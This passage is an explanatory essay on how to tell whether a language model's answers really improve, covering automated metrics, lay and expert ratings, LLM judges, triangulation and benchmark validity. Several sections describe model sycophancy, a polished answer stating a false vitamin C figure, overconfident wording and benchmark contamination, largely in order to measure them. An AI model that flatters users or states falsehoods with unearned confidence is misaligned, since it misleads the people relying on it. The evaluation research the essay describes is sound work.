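# Better answers or better-sounding answers? Testing language model improvements with automated metrics, human ratings and expert review

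## What does it mean for a language model's answers to get better?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions and instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new versions every few months and publish scores to show that each is better than the last. The scores can come from software that compares a model's answers with an answer key, ordinary people who say which of two answers they prefer, or specialists who check answers in depth. These tests sometimes rank versions differently, partly because "better" can mean that answers give readers better grounds for their beliefs or simply that readers like them more.

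Suppose someone asks an old and a new version of a model whether taking vitamin C every day prevents colds. The old version gives a plain answer:

> Vitamin C probably doesn't prevent colds in most people. In trials with over 10,000 people, those who took it caught about as many colds as those who took a placebo. The colds of those who took vitamin C were slightly shorter, by around 8% in adults. It may prevent colds in people under extreme physical strain, such as marathon runners, but those trials were small.

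The new version gives a polished one:

> **Yes! Daily vitamin C is a well-studied way to protect yourself.**
> - **Fewer colds:** regular use cuts your risk of catching a cold by about half.
> - **Faster recovery:** when you do get ill, symptoms clear up sooner.
> - **Safe:** published trials have reported no adverse effects.
>
> It works best if you take it every day instead of waiting for symptoms.

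The claim that vitamin C halves the risk of catching a cold is false for nearly everyone who might ask. In their 2013 Cochrane review of placebo-controlled trials, *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, Hemilä and Chalker pooled results from 10,708 people in the general community. Those taking vitamin C were 97% as likely to catch a cold as those taking a placebo (a risk ratio of 0.97). The risk did halve in five trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises. The rest of the polished answer is mostly right, which makes the error harder to spot.

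A lay rater, someone with no special knowledge of the subject, could easily prefer the polished answer because it is direct and well organised, and nothing in it looks wrong. The plain answer would get the point under an answer key that lists "no" as correct. If the question had been whether vitamin C has *any* effect on colds, the correct answer would be "yes", both answers would pass, and the false figure would go unnoticed. A specialist in respiratory infections would probably recognise where the figure came from and rank the plain answer first, but might complain that it omits what happens when people start taking vitamin C only after they fall ill.

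### Epistemic quality

Epistemic quality is how well an answer supports justified belief. It has five parts, and an answer can fail on one of them while doing well on the others.

- *Accuracy*: the claims are true. "Vitamin C halves the number of colds people catch" fails.
- *Valid reasoning*: the conclusion follows from the reasons. "Antibiotics don't help with a cold, because most colds go away by themselves" fails even though its conclusion is right. Treatment can speed up recovery from plenty of illnesses that go away by themselves. Antibiotics are useless here because viruses cause colds.
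- *Use of evidence*: the answer represents the evidence fairly. "A large trial found a benefit from taking 8 grams when symptoms start" is true, but a reader would never guess that the seven comparisons of this kind, covering 3,249 colds, showed no consistent effect.
- *Calibration*: confidence matches the evidence. "Vitamin C definitely halves colds in marathon runners" is too strong for five trials with 598 people. "Nobody has any idea whether vitamin C prevents colds" is too weak for the trials in the general community.
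- *Relevant completeness*: the answer includes what the asker needs. A soldier about to leave for an Arctic exercise who reads only "no, it doesn't prevent colds" has missed the one finding that applied. A list of the 200 or so cold viruses would add nothing for anybody.

Calibration should be considered separately from accuracy because an accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found that models with similar accuracy differed threefold in calibration. A model's wording can also convey a different level of confidence from its internal probabilities. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of legal guidance phrased as settled doctrine, which may mislead non-experts even if the model's internal probabilities are sound.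 Epistemic quality depends on the wording because readers don't see the probabilities.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the effects of advanced AI, proposes a longer list of tests called "epistemic virtue evals" (evaluations). The set would be open, with public rankings of the major systems. Testers would detect bias towards a model's own maker by changing which company holds a position and checking whether the model's verdict changes. They would detect sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by changing the opinion that the user seems to hold. Clarity tests would penalise hedging that obscures what an answer commits to. The most demanding proposal is "pedantic mode", in which software extracts every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer and checks each one against sources. The polished vitamin C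 answer would lose marks on this test, even if the rest of it did well.

*Pander Score* (2026) offers a continuous measure of sycophancy. *epistemic-bench*, a prototype with seven measures close to Forethought's list, includes a question from a parent whose nine-month-old has eaten a little honey. The testers ask it neutrally, then again with the parent asserting the hoped-for answer, and the model's answer should not change. A grader who reads only one of the two replies cannot tell whether it did, and each reply may look reasonable by itself.

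Forethought argues that such tests are worth building because developers can train for what they can measure, and without the tests companies may optimise for engagement. It concedes that a test capturing everything of interest would be hard to build, but thinks an imperfect one is still useful, and suggests varying the methods so that developers cannot tune their models to a fixed target. Forethought's earlier *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests experiments on whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after discussing related matters with an AI. Such experiments come closer to the definition above than any score on the text of an answer.

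In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that a trustworthy system needs competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. Competence includes telling established fact apart from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognising when a scientific consensus is firm despite a vocal minority that disputes it. Falsifiability means that the system lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can check them, and on request states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Virtuous behaviour covers truthfulness, humility about the limits of its knowledge and willingness to revise its conclusions. They also point out that most existing tests of factual accuracy are narrow sets of questions drawn from fixed collections of text.

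Marchal and colleagues also note that users may find a system unhelpful or pedantic when it adds context or a minority view, so user satisfaction and epistemic responsibility can conflict. Some users ignore longer explanations, while others trust the system more merely because an explanation is there. If this is right, improving an answer can make it less popular, which is a serious difficulty for measurement.

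### Style and perceived improvement

Style is any feature of presentation that can change while the claims, evidence and stated confidence stay the same. Length, formatting and fluency are the usual examples. Putting the plain vitamin C answer under bold headings would leave its content intact, but changing its "probably not" to "definitely not" would change its stated confidence. The boundary is not always this clear. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, scores style and substance separately but treats them as overlapping.

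Perceived improvement is a rise in how highly graders rate a model's answers, or how often they prefer them, whatever the cause. The graders may be lay raters, specialists or language models. Perceived improvement can also be real, as when graders prefer a new version because it corrects the old one's mistakes.

### Who judges, and at what price

Three measures recur throughout the literature: automated metrics, which are scores computed without a person judging each answer; ratings by lay people; and review by experts with professional knowledge of the subject. Developers also use LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or compare other models' answers. The table gives only orders of magnitude.

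| Judge | What the judge sees | Time | Cost of 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The model's final answer and the correct one | Seconds for 1,000 | About a cent |
| LLM judge | The answers, instructions, sometimes a list of criteria | Minutes to hours for 1,000 | Under $1 to $50 |
| Lay rater | Two answers, or two short conversations | 1 to 15 minutes each | $200 to £2,250 in pay |
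| Expert reviewer | The request, any source files, the competing answers | Often an hour or more each | Up to $500,000 |

The figures of one cent for an answer key and $50 for an LLM judge come from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which collects approximate ranges from earlier studies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports newer, lower prices of $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand checks, though each check covers a single criterion rather than a whole answer. LLM judges generally cost less than people, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that they are not cheap in every set-up.

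The price of a lay rater's judgement depends on how much work it involves. In *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in models, 492 Americans each compared five pairs of answers in about five minutes, at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a comparison. The 23,404 participants in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) did more work. Each chose a topic, talked with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and then compared the models on five criteria. The median participant took about 15 minutes, at £9 an hour.

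Expert review is much more expensive, so expert samples are usually small. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and other work without knowing whether a person or a model had made each piece. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's rate at up to $500 an hour, and at that rate a thousand hour-long comparisons would cost $500,000.

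An LLM judge costs about as much as other automated methods, but its judgements are often closer in kind to a human rater's, depending largely on the question. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, a model checked work against objective criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance, and disagreed with the majority of human experts on only 3.8% of them. When Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to pick the better of two pieces of work overall, it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three different LLM judges for similar comparisons, and any two of them agreed on 72 to 77% of cases. These figures come from different tasks and scales, so they are not strictly comparable. But whether a number is correct is a much narrower question than which report is better,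 and a model that answers the broader question has to weigh accuracy against presentation as a person does, so its verdicts are best read alongside those of human raters.

### Paired comparison and win rate

Most preference ratings come from paired comparison. A rater sees two answers to the same request, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, people tend to agree more on such choices than on scores from 1 to 5 because choosing is simpler. This agreement makes the ratings more reliable, meaning more consistent, but it doesn't show that raters are judging the right quality.

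The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer one model's answer, and it depends on how ties are counted. If a new version wins 45 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 35, its win rate is 45% if only wins count, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 65% if each tie counts as a full win. Patwardhan and colleagues count ties in full when they report that 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, was at least as good as a human professional's.

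When many models are compared, a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking. It gives each model a rating. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the chance that A beats B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a model rated one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. In the best-known public use of the method, described in Arena's *FAQ*, visitors to a website put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote, and the votes determine the ranking.

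A win rate doesn't show why people preferred one model to another. Petrova and colleagues found that participants declared an overall tie in only 10% of cases. Ties were more common on communication style (17 to 20%, depending on age), task performance and reasoning (32 to 39%), and trust, ethics and safety (65%). Participants were therefore often willing to name a winner even when they could not separate the models on reasoning or trust. This evidence is only suggestive, because Petrova and colleagues note that the ties on trust could also have arisen if the models were about equally safe or the conversations seldom raised the issue.

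Developers also use people's preferences to train models. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. LMArena, now called Arena, has told its users that their preferences have changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

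### Four explanations for a higher rating

When graders prefer a new version to the old one, there are four possible explanations.

- Content improved. The new version corrects a wrong figure, say, and its answers otherwise look the same.
- Only style changed. The claims, evidence and confidence are what they were, in a more attractive layout.
- Both changed for the better.
- Style improved while content got worse, as in the vitamin C example.

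An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model's answers have become more accurate or only better presented. They gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, extra instructions to check its work for correctness, inspect the layout and avoid excess words. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDF files, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The presentation certainly improved. GPT-5 may also have made fewer mistakes in its calculations, but we can't tell from the rise in win rate alone.

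## When does agreement among different measures count as evidence?

To find out whether GPT-5's calculations improved, we can measure them again by a different method, such as checking the figures against an answer key or having accountants review the spreadsheets. If those checks also show a gain, we should be more confident that the work improved. How much more confident depends on whether the measures tend to be wrong in the same cases. Three groups of raters who all like tidy formatting will all overrate a tidy wrong answer, and adding more groups with the same preference wouldn't correct the error.

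Social scientists use the term triangulation to mean studying the same question with several methods whose errors they expect to differ. The idea is older than the term, and people used it long before anyone explained why it should work.

### Du Bois, Campbell and Fiske

An early example is *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's study of a mostly Black district of Philadelphia. Du Bois wanted to know what each household earned but had no written accounts, so he used four substitutes: what the family told him, the average pay for its members' occupations, their estimates of how much working time they lost, and how well off the household looked, judging by the home, the rent and the presence of lodgers. He distrusted all four. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, read his procedure as a kind of vote. Du Bois put a household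 in an income bracket when at least three of the methods indicated it, usually giving most weight to the family's own report. He thought that the methods "may perhaps have corrected to some extent the errors of each", but gave no argument that they would.

Sixty years later the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) turned the idea into a test of psychological measurements. In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) follow them in defining triangulation as the use of several methods to measure or detect the same property, to find out whether a result is an artefact of one method. Campbell and Fiske also looked for disagreement between measures of different traits. If a questionnaire gives similar scores for courage and honesty, the scores may be similar only because they come from the same questionnaire.

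### Why a vote among methods can beat a single method

Heesen and colleagues supply the argument that Du Bois left out. They treat methods as voters and possible answers as candidates. Suppose a household belongs in one of four income brackets and researchers have three methods for identifying the right one. Each method has a one in three chance of picking the right bracket and a two in nine chance of picking each wrong one. The methods err independently of one another.

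A "purist" chooses one method and believes its result, and is therefore right 27 times in 81. A triangulator believes the most common of the three results, and picks one at random if all three differ. All three methods are right 3 times in 81, and exactly two are right 18 times. In another 24 cases, one method is right and the other two give different wrong answers, so the triangulator guesses among three brackets and gets 8 right. In total, the triangulator is right 29 times in 81.

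The gain is small, from 33% to 36%, but it grows with the number of methods. The paper's first theorem covers any number of equally good, independent methods that are more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With three or more, the triangulator always does better than the purist, and the triangulator's chance of being right approaches 100% as methods are added.

A purist could reply that this assumes every method is better than guesswork. Heesen and colleagues therefore consider the case most favourable to purism, in which one method is always right and the other two are pure guesswork. Anyone who knows which method is perfect should use it, since the triangulator is right only 9 times in 16. But a purist who doesn't know, and picks a method at random, is right 8 times in 16 (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4), slightly less often than the triangulator. If the good method is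 right only a third of the time, the triangulator is right 41 times in 144 and the purist 40. Further theorems show that the triangulator always keeps some advantage when there are at least three methods.

Triangulation, then, beats choosing a single method blindly. Heesen and colleagues think many social scientists do something close to this, because they tend to end up with the methods of whichever school trained them. People testing language models are less often in that position. An answer key is a nearly perfect way to find out whether a model has got better at long division, and polling lay raters as well would only add noise. The argument is more relevant to cases like the explanation of a medical diagnosis, where the key covers only the final answer, lay raters can't check most of the claims, and specialists may disagree about the evidence.

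The argument depends heavily on the methods being independent. Guesswork does little harm in the example because the two guessing methods rarely give the same answer. If they always gave the same answer, because both went by the look of the house, they would outvote the perfect method whenever they were wrong, and the triangulator would be right only 1 time in 4. The purist who chooses a method at random would still be right half the time. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlation it takes to undo their result, but they advise researchers to count two methods as one if they almost always agree.

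### Gambling on a tie

Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, accepts the vote but objects to choosing at random after a tie. In Trpin's example there are three possible answers, one perfect method and two that guess. The triangulator is right 17 times in 27, and the purist who picks a method blindly is right 15 times. Two of the triangulator's 17 successes are lucky guesses after three-way ties, so in this case the whole advantage of triangulation comes from gambling.

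Trpin recommends that researchers accept the most common answer when there is one and otherwise withhold judgement. Compared with guessing between tied answers, this gives up two true beliefs in the example's 27 cases and avoids four false ones. If a true belief is worth 1, a false belief −1 and no belief 0, the average value is 9/27 for Trpin's policy, 7/27 for triangulation with guessing, and 3/27 for the blind purist. A guess between tied answers is right at most half the time, so withholding judgement is at least as good as guessing if its value is at least halfway from that of a false belief to that of a true one. When three or more answers tie, withholding judgement can be better than guessing even if its value is below halfway.

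A company that has to decide this week whether to release a model may feel that it can't abstain. Trpin responds that what to believe and what to do are separate questions, and that the company should decide as though the inconclusive study had never happened.

The proposal doesn't apply to every disagreement. If two methods agree and the third doesn't, the majority result still decides, even when the third is expert review. Both voting rules treat the methods as interchangeable, which is odd when a crowdworker spends a minute choosing an answer and a specialist spends an hour checking it.

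### What makes measures independent?

Stegenga (2009) argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that triangulation is of limited use because different methods seldom agree. Their results may be inconsistent, with one supporting a claim and another contradicting it, or incongruous, so that they can't be compared without further assumptions. In language model evaluation, for example, an accuracy score of 71%, a win rate of 58% and a page of criticism from a cardiologist neither agree nor conflict until someone decides what each implies about whether the model has improved.

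Stegenga's main example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians mostly thought it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks did not spread over long distances and nurses rarely caught it unless they had given close care. Virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, and pointed to animal studies, mathematical models and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger had infected many others. Health departments had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidance cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the evidence had been weighed.

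He also objects that scientists have no criterion for when two methods are independent. New techniques are often calibrated against old ones, so later agreement between them is weaker evidence. The same problem arises with language models. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual way to validate an automated metric is to check that it correlates with human judgements. If developers keep the metrics that match human ratings and discard the others, some of the agreement they later observe comes from that selection.

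Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that triangulation doesn't need a general criterion of independence. Triangulation is meant to control for the likely errors of each method, so two methods can share any number of background assumptions as long as they don't share the errors that could have produced the result in question. Researchers can usually find out something about those errors, and methods that are only partly independent still provide some support.

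On this view, two methods can be independent for one question but not for another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents produced by nerve cells. They make largely independent errors about which area of the brain is active, but they are much less independent as evidence about what kind of thinking is happening, because both then rely on the same theory of what each area does. Similarly, lay raters and specialists might make independent errors about whether a dosage is correct but share a preference for confident prose.

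Experiments can reveal shared errors even when nobody fully understands the methods. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, brain researchers finally became convinced that fMRI was reliable when an experiment showed that electrically stimulating a macaque's brain produced the expected images. An evaluator could do something similar by planting a known mistake in an answer, or changing only its layout, and seeing which measures' results change.

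Their reply on conflicting results is weaker. If researchers can say how much weight each method deserves, a contrary result should lower their confidence accordingly. If they can't, they should suspend judgement. This is reasonable, but it concedes much to Stegenga, who complained that nobody knows the weights.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, then separated two things that people mean by independence. Methods have *ontic independence* when they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Results have *conditional probabilistic independence* when, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and results E₁ and E₂:

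P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same must hold if H is false, and each result must support H on its own. Stegenga and Menon prove that under these conditions the two results together always support H more than either does alone, which ontic independence does not guarantee.

Evidence often fails even the weaker test because the different measures all depend on one thing, such as how a sample was prepared. In the 1950s and 1960s biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both light and electron microscopes, which work on different principles. But the evidence depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists now regard mesosomes as an artefact. A shared dependence doesn't make the conclusion false, however. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that the substance which transforms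 one type of bacteria into another is DNA. They were right, but critics fairly pointed out that all six used the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% protein without the tests detecting it.

Two results can each support a hypothesis but together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half the suspects live in La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens even though the laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing in common.

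Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't think such cases are especially common. Their more practical worry is that researchers can rarely know that their results meet the probabilistic condition. Kuorikoski and Marchionni use much the same condition as their ideal, so the two pairs disagree mostly about how well researchers can judge how close their results come to it.

### How much three positive results are worth

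An invented example can show how much independence matters. Suppose a new version of a model is equally likely to have improved in content or to have changed only in style. An evaluator has three measures, each of which gives a positive result when the new version comes out better. The probability of a positive result on each measure is 0.8 if the content improved and 0.4 if only the style changed, since style sometimes affects the score.

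A positive result is therefore twice as likely if the content improved as if it did not (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, one positive result doubles the odds that the content improved from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If the measures are independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense, a second positive result doubles the odds again to 4:1, and a third raises them to 8:1, a probability of 8/9.

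Now suppose that all three measures share one bias so completely that they always give the same result. Once the first result is known, the other two are certain, so the odds stay at 2:1 and the probability at 2/3.

Real measures fall between full independence and complete overlap, and even a fairly small overlap can make their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose one style change in four is so persuasive that it produces a positive result on every measure, while any other style change does so on each measure independently with a probability of 0.2. Each measure alone is as good as before, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. But the chance of three positive results when only style changed rises from 0.064 to 0.256. When content improved, the chance is 0.512 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), only twice as high.

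| Positive results, with none negative | Independent errors | Results always identical | One style change in four misleads every measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% | 67% |

In the last column, the third positive result slightly lowers the probability that the content improved, much as the second clue did in La Jolla. This is because a real improvement often fails to show up on at least one of the three imperfect measures, while the persuasive changes in style show up on all three.

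The example also shows the limits of counting votes. If two of three independent measures give positive results and the third a negative one, the new version wins a majority vote, but the probability is only 57%, lower than after one positive result alone.

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share. Going from a hundred lay raters to ten thousand makes the average more reliable because individual slips and whims cancel out, but if most of the raters prefer long answers, the average will still reflect that preference.

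### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In practice, evaluators don't know these probabilities, but they can use Campbell and Fiske's matrix to look for shared bias in the scores themselves. The matrix requires at least two qualities ("traits") and at least two methods of measuring each.

Suppose that lay raters, experts and an automated metric each score 40 models on accuracy and clarity. The metric does this by comparing the wording of each answer with that of reference answers. Each model then has six scores, and the matrix shows how strongly each pair of scores correlates across the models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. By convention, the diagonal shows each score's reliability, or how well it agrees with itself when the measurement is repeated. The numbers are invented.

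| | Accuracy: metric | Accuracy: lay | Accuracy: expert | Clarity: metric | Clarity: lay | Clarity: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: metric | 0.95 | | | | | |
| Accuracy: lay | 0.60 | 0.85 | | | | |
| Accuracy: expert | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | | | |
| Clarity: metric | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | | |
| Clarity: lay | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| Clarity: expert | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

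This is the pattern an evaluator hopes for. The three accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 to 0.75 even though they come from very different methods, and the clarity scores do too, at 0.60 to 0.70. This agreement is called convergent validity. Accuracy and clarity scores from the same method correlate at only 0.15 to 0.30, so the raters can evidently tell the two qualities apart. This separation is called divergent validity, though many psychologists call it discriminant validity.

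The same study could also have come out like this:

| | Accuracy: metric | Accuracy: lay | Accuracy: expert | Clarity: metric | Clarity: lay | Clarity: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: metric | 0.95 | | | | | |
| Accuracy: lay | 0.15 | 0.85 | | | | |
| Accuracy: expert | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.85 | | | |
| Clarity: metric | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 | | |
| Clarity: lay | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 | |
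| Clarity: expert | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Here each method's two scores correlate with each other but barely with any other scores. Lay ratings of accuracy correlate at 0.80 with lay ratings of clarity but at only 0.20 with expert ratings of accuracy. Perhaps the lay raters based both scores mostly on how much they liked the answer. The reliabilities are the same as before, so checking only for consistency would not have revealed the problem.

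If style influenced every method, nearly all the correlations would be high, including those between lay ratings of clarity and expert ratings of accuracy. An evaluator who had collected only the accuracy scores would see the three methods agree closely. But the correlations could also all be high because the better models are both more accurate and clearer. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs answers in which accuracy and clarity vary separately.

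Xiao and colleagues applied the matrix to SummEval, a collection of 1,700 summaries of news articles written by 17 models. Three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a separate method and measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Different experts' scores for coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, which is encouraging. But the same expert's scores for coherence and relevance, which are supposed to be different qualities, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic in both cases.

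Fluency did worse. One expert's fluency scores correlated more strongly with the other two experts' relevance scores (0.74 and 0.72) than with their fluency scores (0.53 and 0.63). With only 17 models, small differences between correlations don't mean much, but fluency scores should agree more with each other than with relevance scores. The scores were still very consistent, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.98.

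The automated metrics had similar trouble separating one quality from another. G-Eval is a method in which an LLM judge scores one quality at a time. With GPT-4 as the judge, its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance. G-Eval's scores for different qualities often correlated with one another at more than 0.70. An older metric, SummaQA, correlated only with the experts' consistency scores. Xiao and colleagues count this in its favour as a measure of consistency, even though G-Eval's correlation with the experts was slightly higher. They also warn that confusions in the expert ratings may spread to any new metric that developers train or validate on those ratings.

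### Do two LLM judges count as two measures?

Since LLM judges are cheap, evaluators often use several, preferably from different companies, and treat their agreement as a safeguard. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this practice. The researchers collected 6,191 riddles written by native speakers in 62 communities and put nearly all of them to 28 model configurations. Native speakers scored more than half of the 170,520 responses. Two LLM judges, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored most of the responses that had not been scored by people or simple rules.

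Both judges were excellent by the usual standard. Two native speakers separately scored a sample of 4,018 answers and agreed on which were correct at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Each judge agreed with the speakers at 0.79 to 0.81, so either could apparently replace a second human scorer.

But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. If each judge were wrong about one answer in ten and their errors were independent, each would share only about a tenth of its errors with the other. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes by the native speakers, who also disagree at times. But random slips by the speakers would not explain the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found. Individual judges rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of those that speakers had simply marked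 correct. Both judges were given the reference answer, which may have been a bottleneck like the preparation of the bacteria. The native speakers had it too, but they also knew other local names for things.

The judges were also too lenient with the strongest models. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Nguyen and colleagues let the judges settle a score only when they agree. This rule filters out errors that only one judge makes, but not errors they share, and adding a third judge that makes the same errors would not remove them.

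The second judge was still useful when it disagreed with the first. When the judges disagreed, native speakers also disagreed with each other about whether the answer was correct in 27% of cases, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. An evaluator could sensibly use two LLM judges to decide which answers a person should look at. But agreement between the judges is much weaker evidence than two independent results, and in this study it was least reliable for unusual correct answers and for wrong answers from the best models.

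## What do automated metrics capture, and what do they miss?

Good prose can sway an LLM judge that reads a whole answer, just as it can sway a person. Many automated metrics avoid this by testing something much narrower, such as whether the final answer matches an answer key or whether sources support each claim, so each metric covers only part of epistemic quality.

### Accuracy against an answer key

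The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions are multiple choice or have numerical answers, software can compare the model's answers with an answer key, and a wrong answer gets no credit however well it is written.

Evaluators still have to decide how to count questions that a model declines to answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests five training methods meant to make models state fewer falsehoods. It applies each method to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asks every version 1,000 short factual questions. The table shows the original model and three of the five methods.

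| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

FactGRPO has the highest accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions, up from 15% before training. FLAME does best if only attempted questions count, because it declined more questions than the original model, though it got no more right. A company could present either method as an improvement by publishing only one of these columns.

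When answers are free text, researchers often use a language model to decide whether an answer such as "the French capital" matches "Paris" in the answer key. Amatya and colleagues had a second model regrade the answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and up to a third of the verdicts changed. Checking answers against a key also doesn't test reasoning, so the faulty argument about antibiotics and colds would get full marks for its correct conclusion.

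### Do benchmarks measure the right thing?

A benchmark with an error-free answer key can still test the wrong quality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for language model benchmarks, then used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant papers. Twenty-nine experts made the final selection and assessed each selected paper.

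Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. For example, "harmlessness" has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, so a new model can gain three points on a "reasoning" benchmark whose makers offered no evidence that it measures reasoning. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52) on the 46 papers that two of them assessed, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

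Narrow questions are one reason a score may not generalise. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so we can't judge from a high score how well a model handles awkward numbers.

Another is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training text and the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Its score can then rise even if neither the style nor the general quality of its answers has changed. This has probably happened with GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems, and Bean and colleagues think contamination has likely contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over time. They add that scores can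 also rise more slowly without any leak, because the many developers working on the same benchmark keep the techniques that raise its score, and some of those techniques help with nothing else. They recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions secret and test for leaks.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and are hard to tell apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, a rise from 97% to 98% is only ten more correct answers, which chance could easily produce. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. A flat score on a saturated benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a new version hasn't improved.

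### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most questions people ask language models don't have one-word answers. For longer answers, evaluators can use software that checks each claim separately, in three steps.

1. The software splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so that "It ended in 1945" becomes "The Second World War ended in 1945".
2. It retrieves evidence about each claim, often through a web search.
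3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

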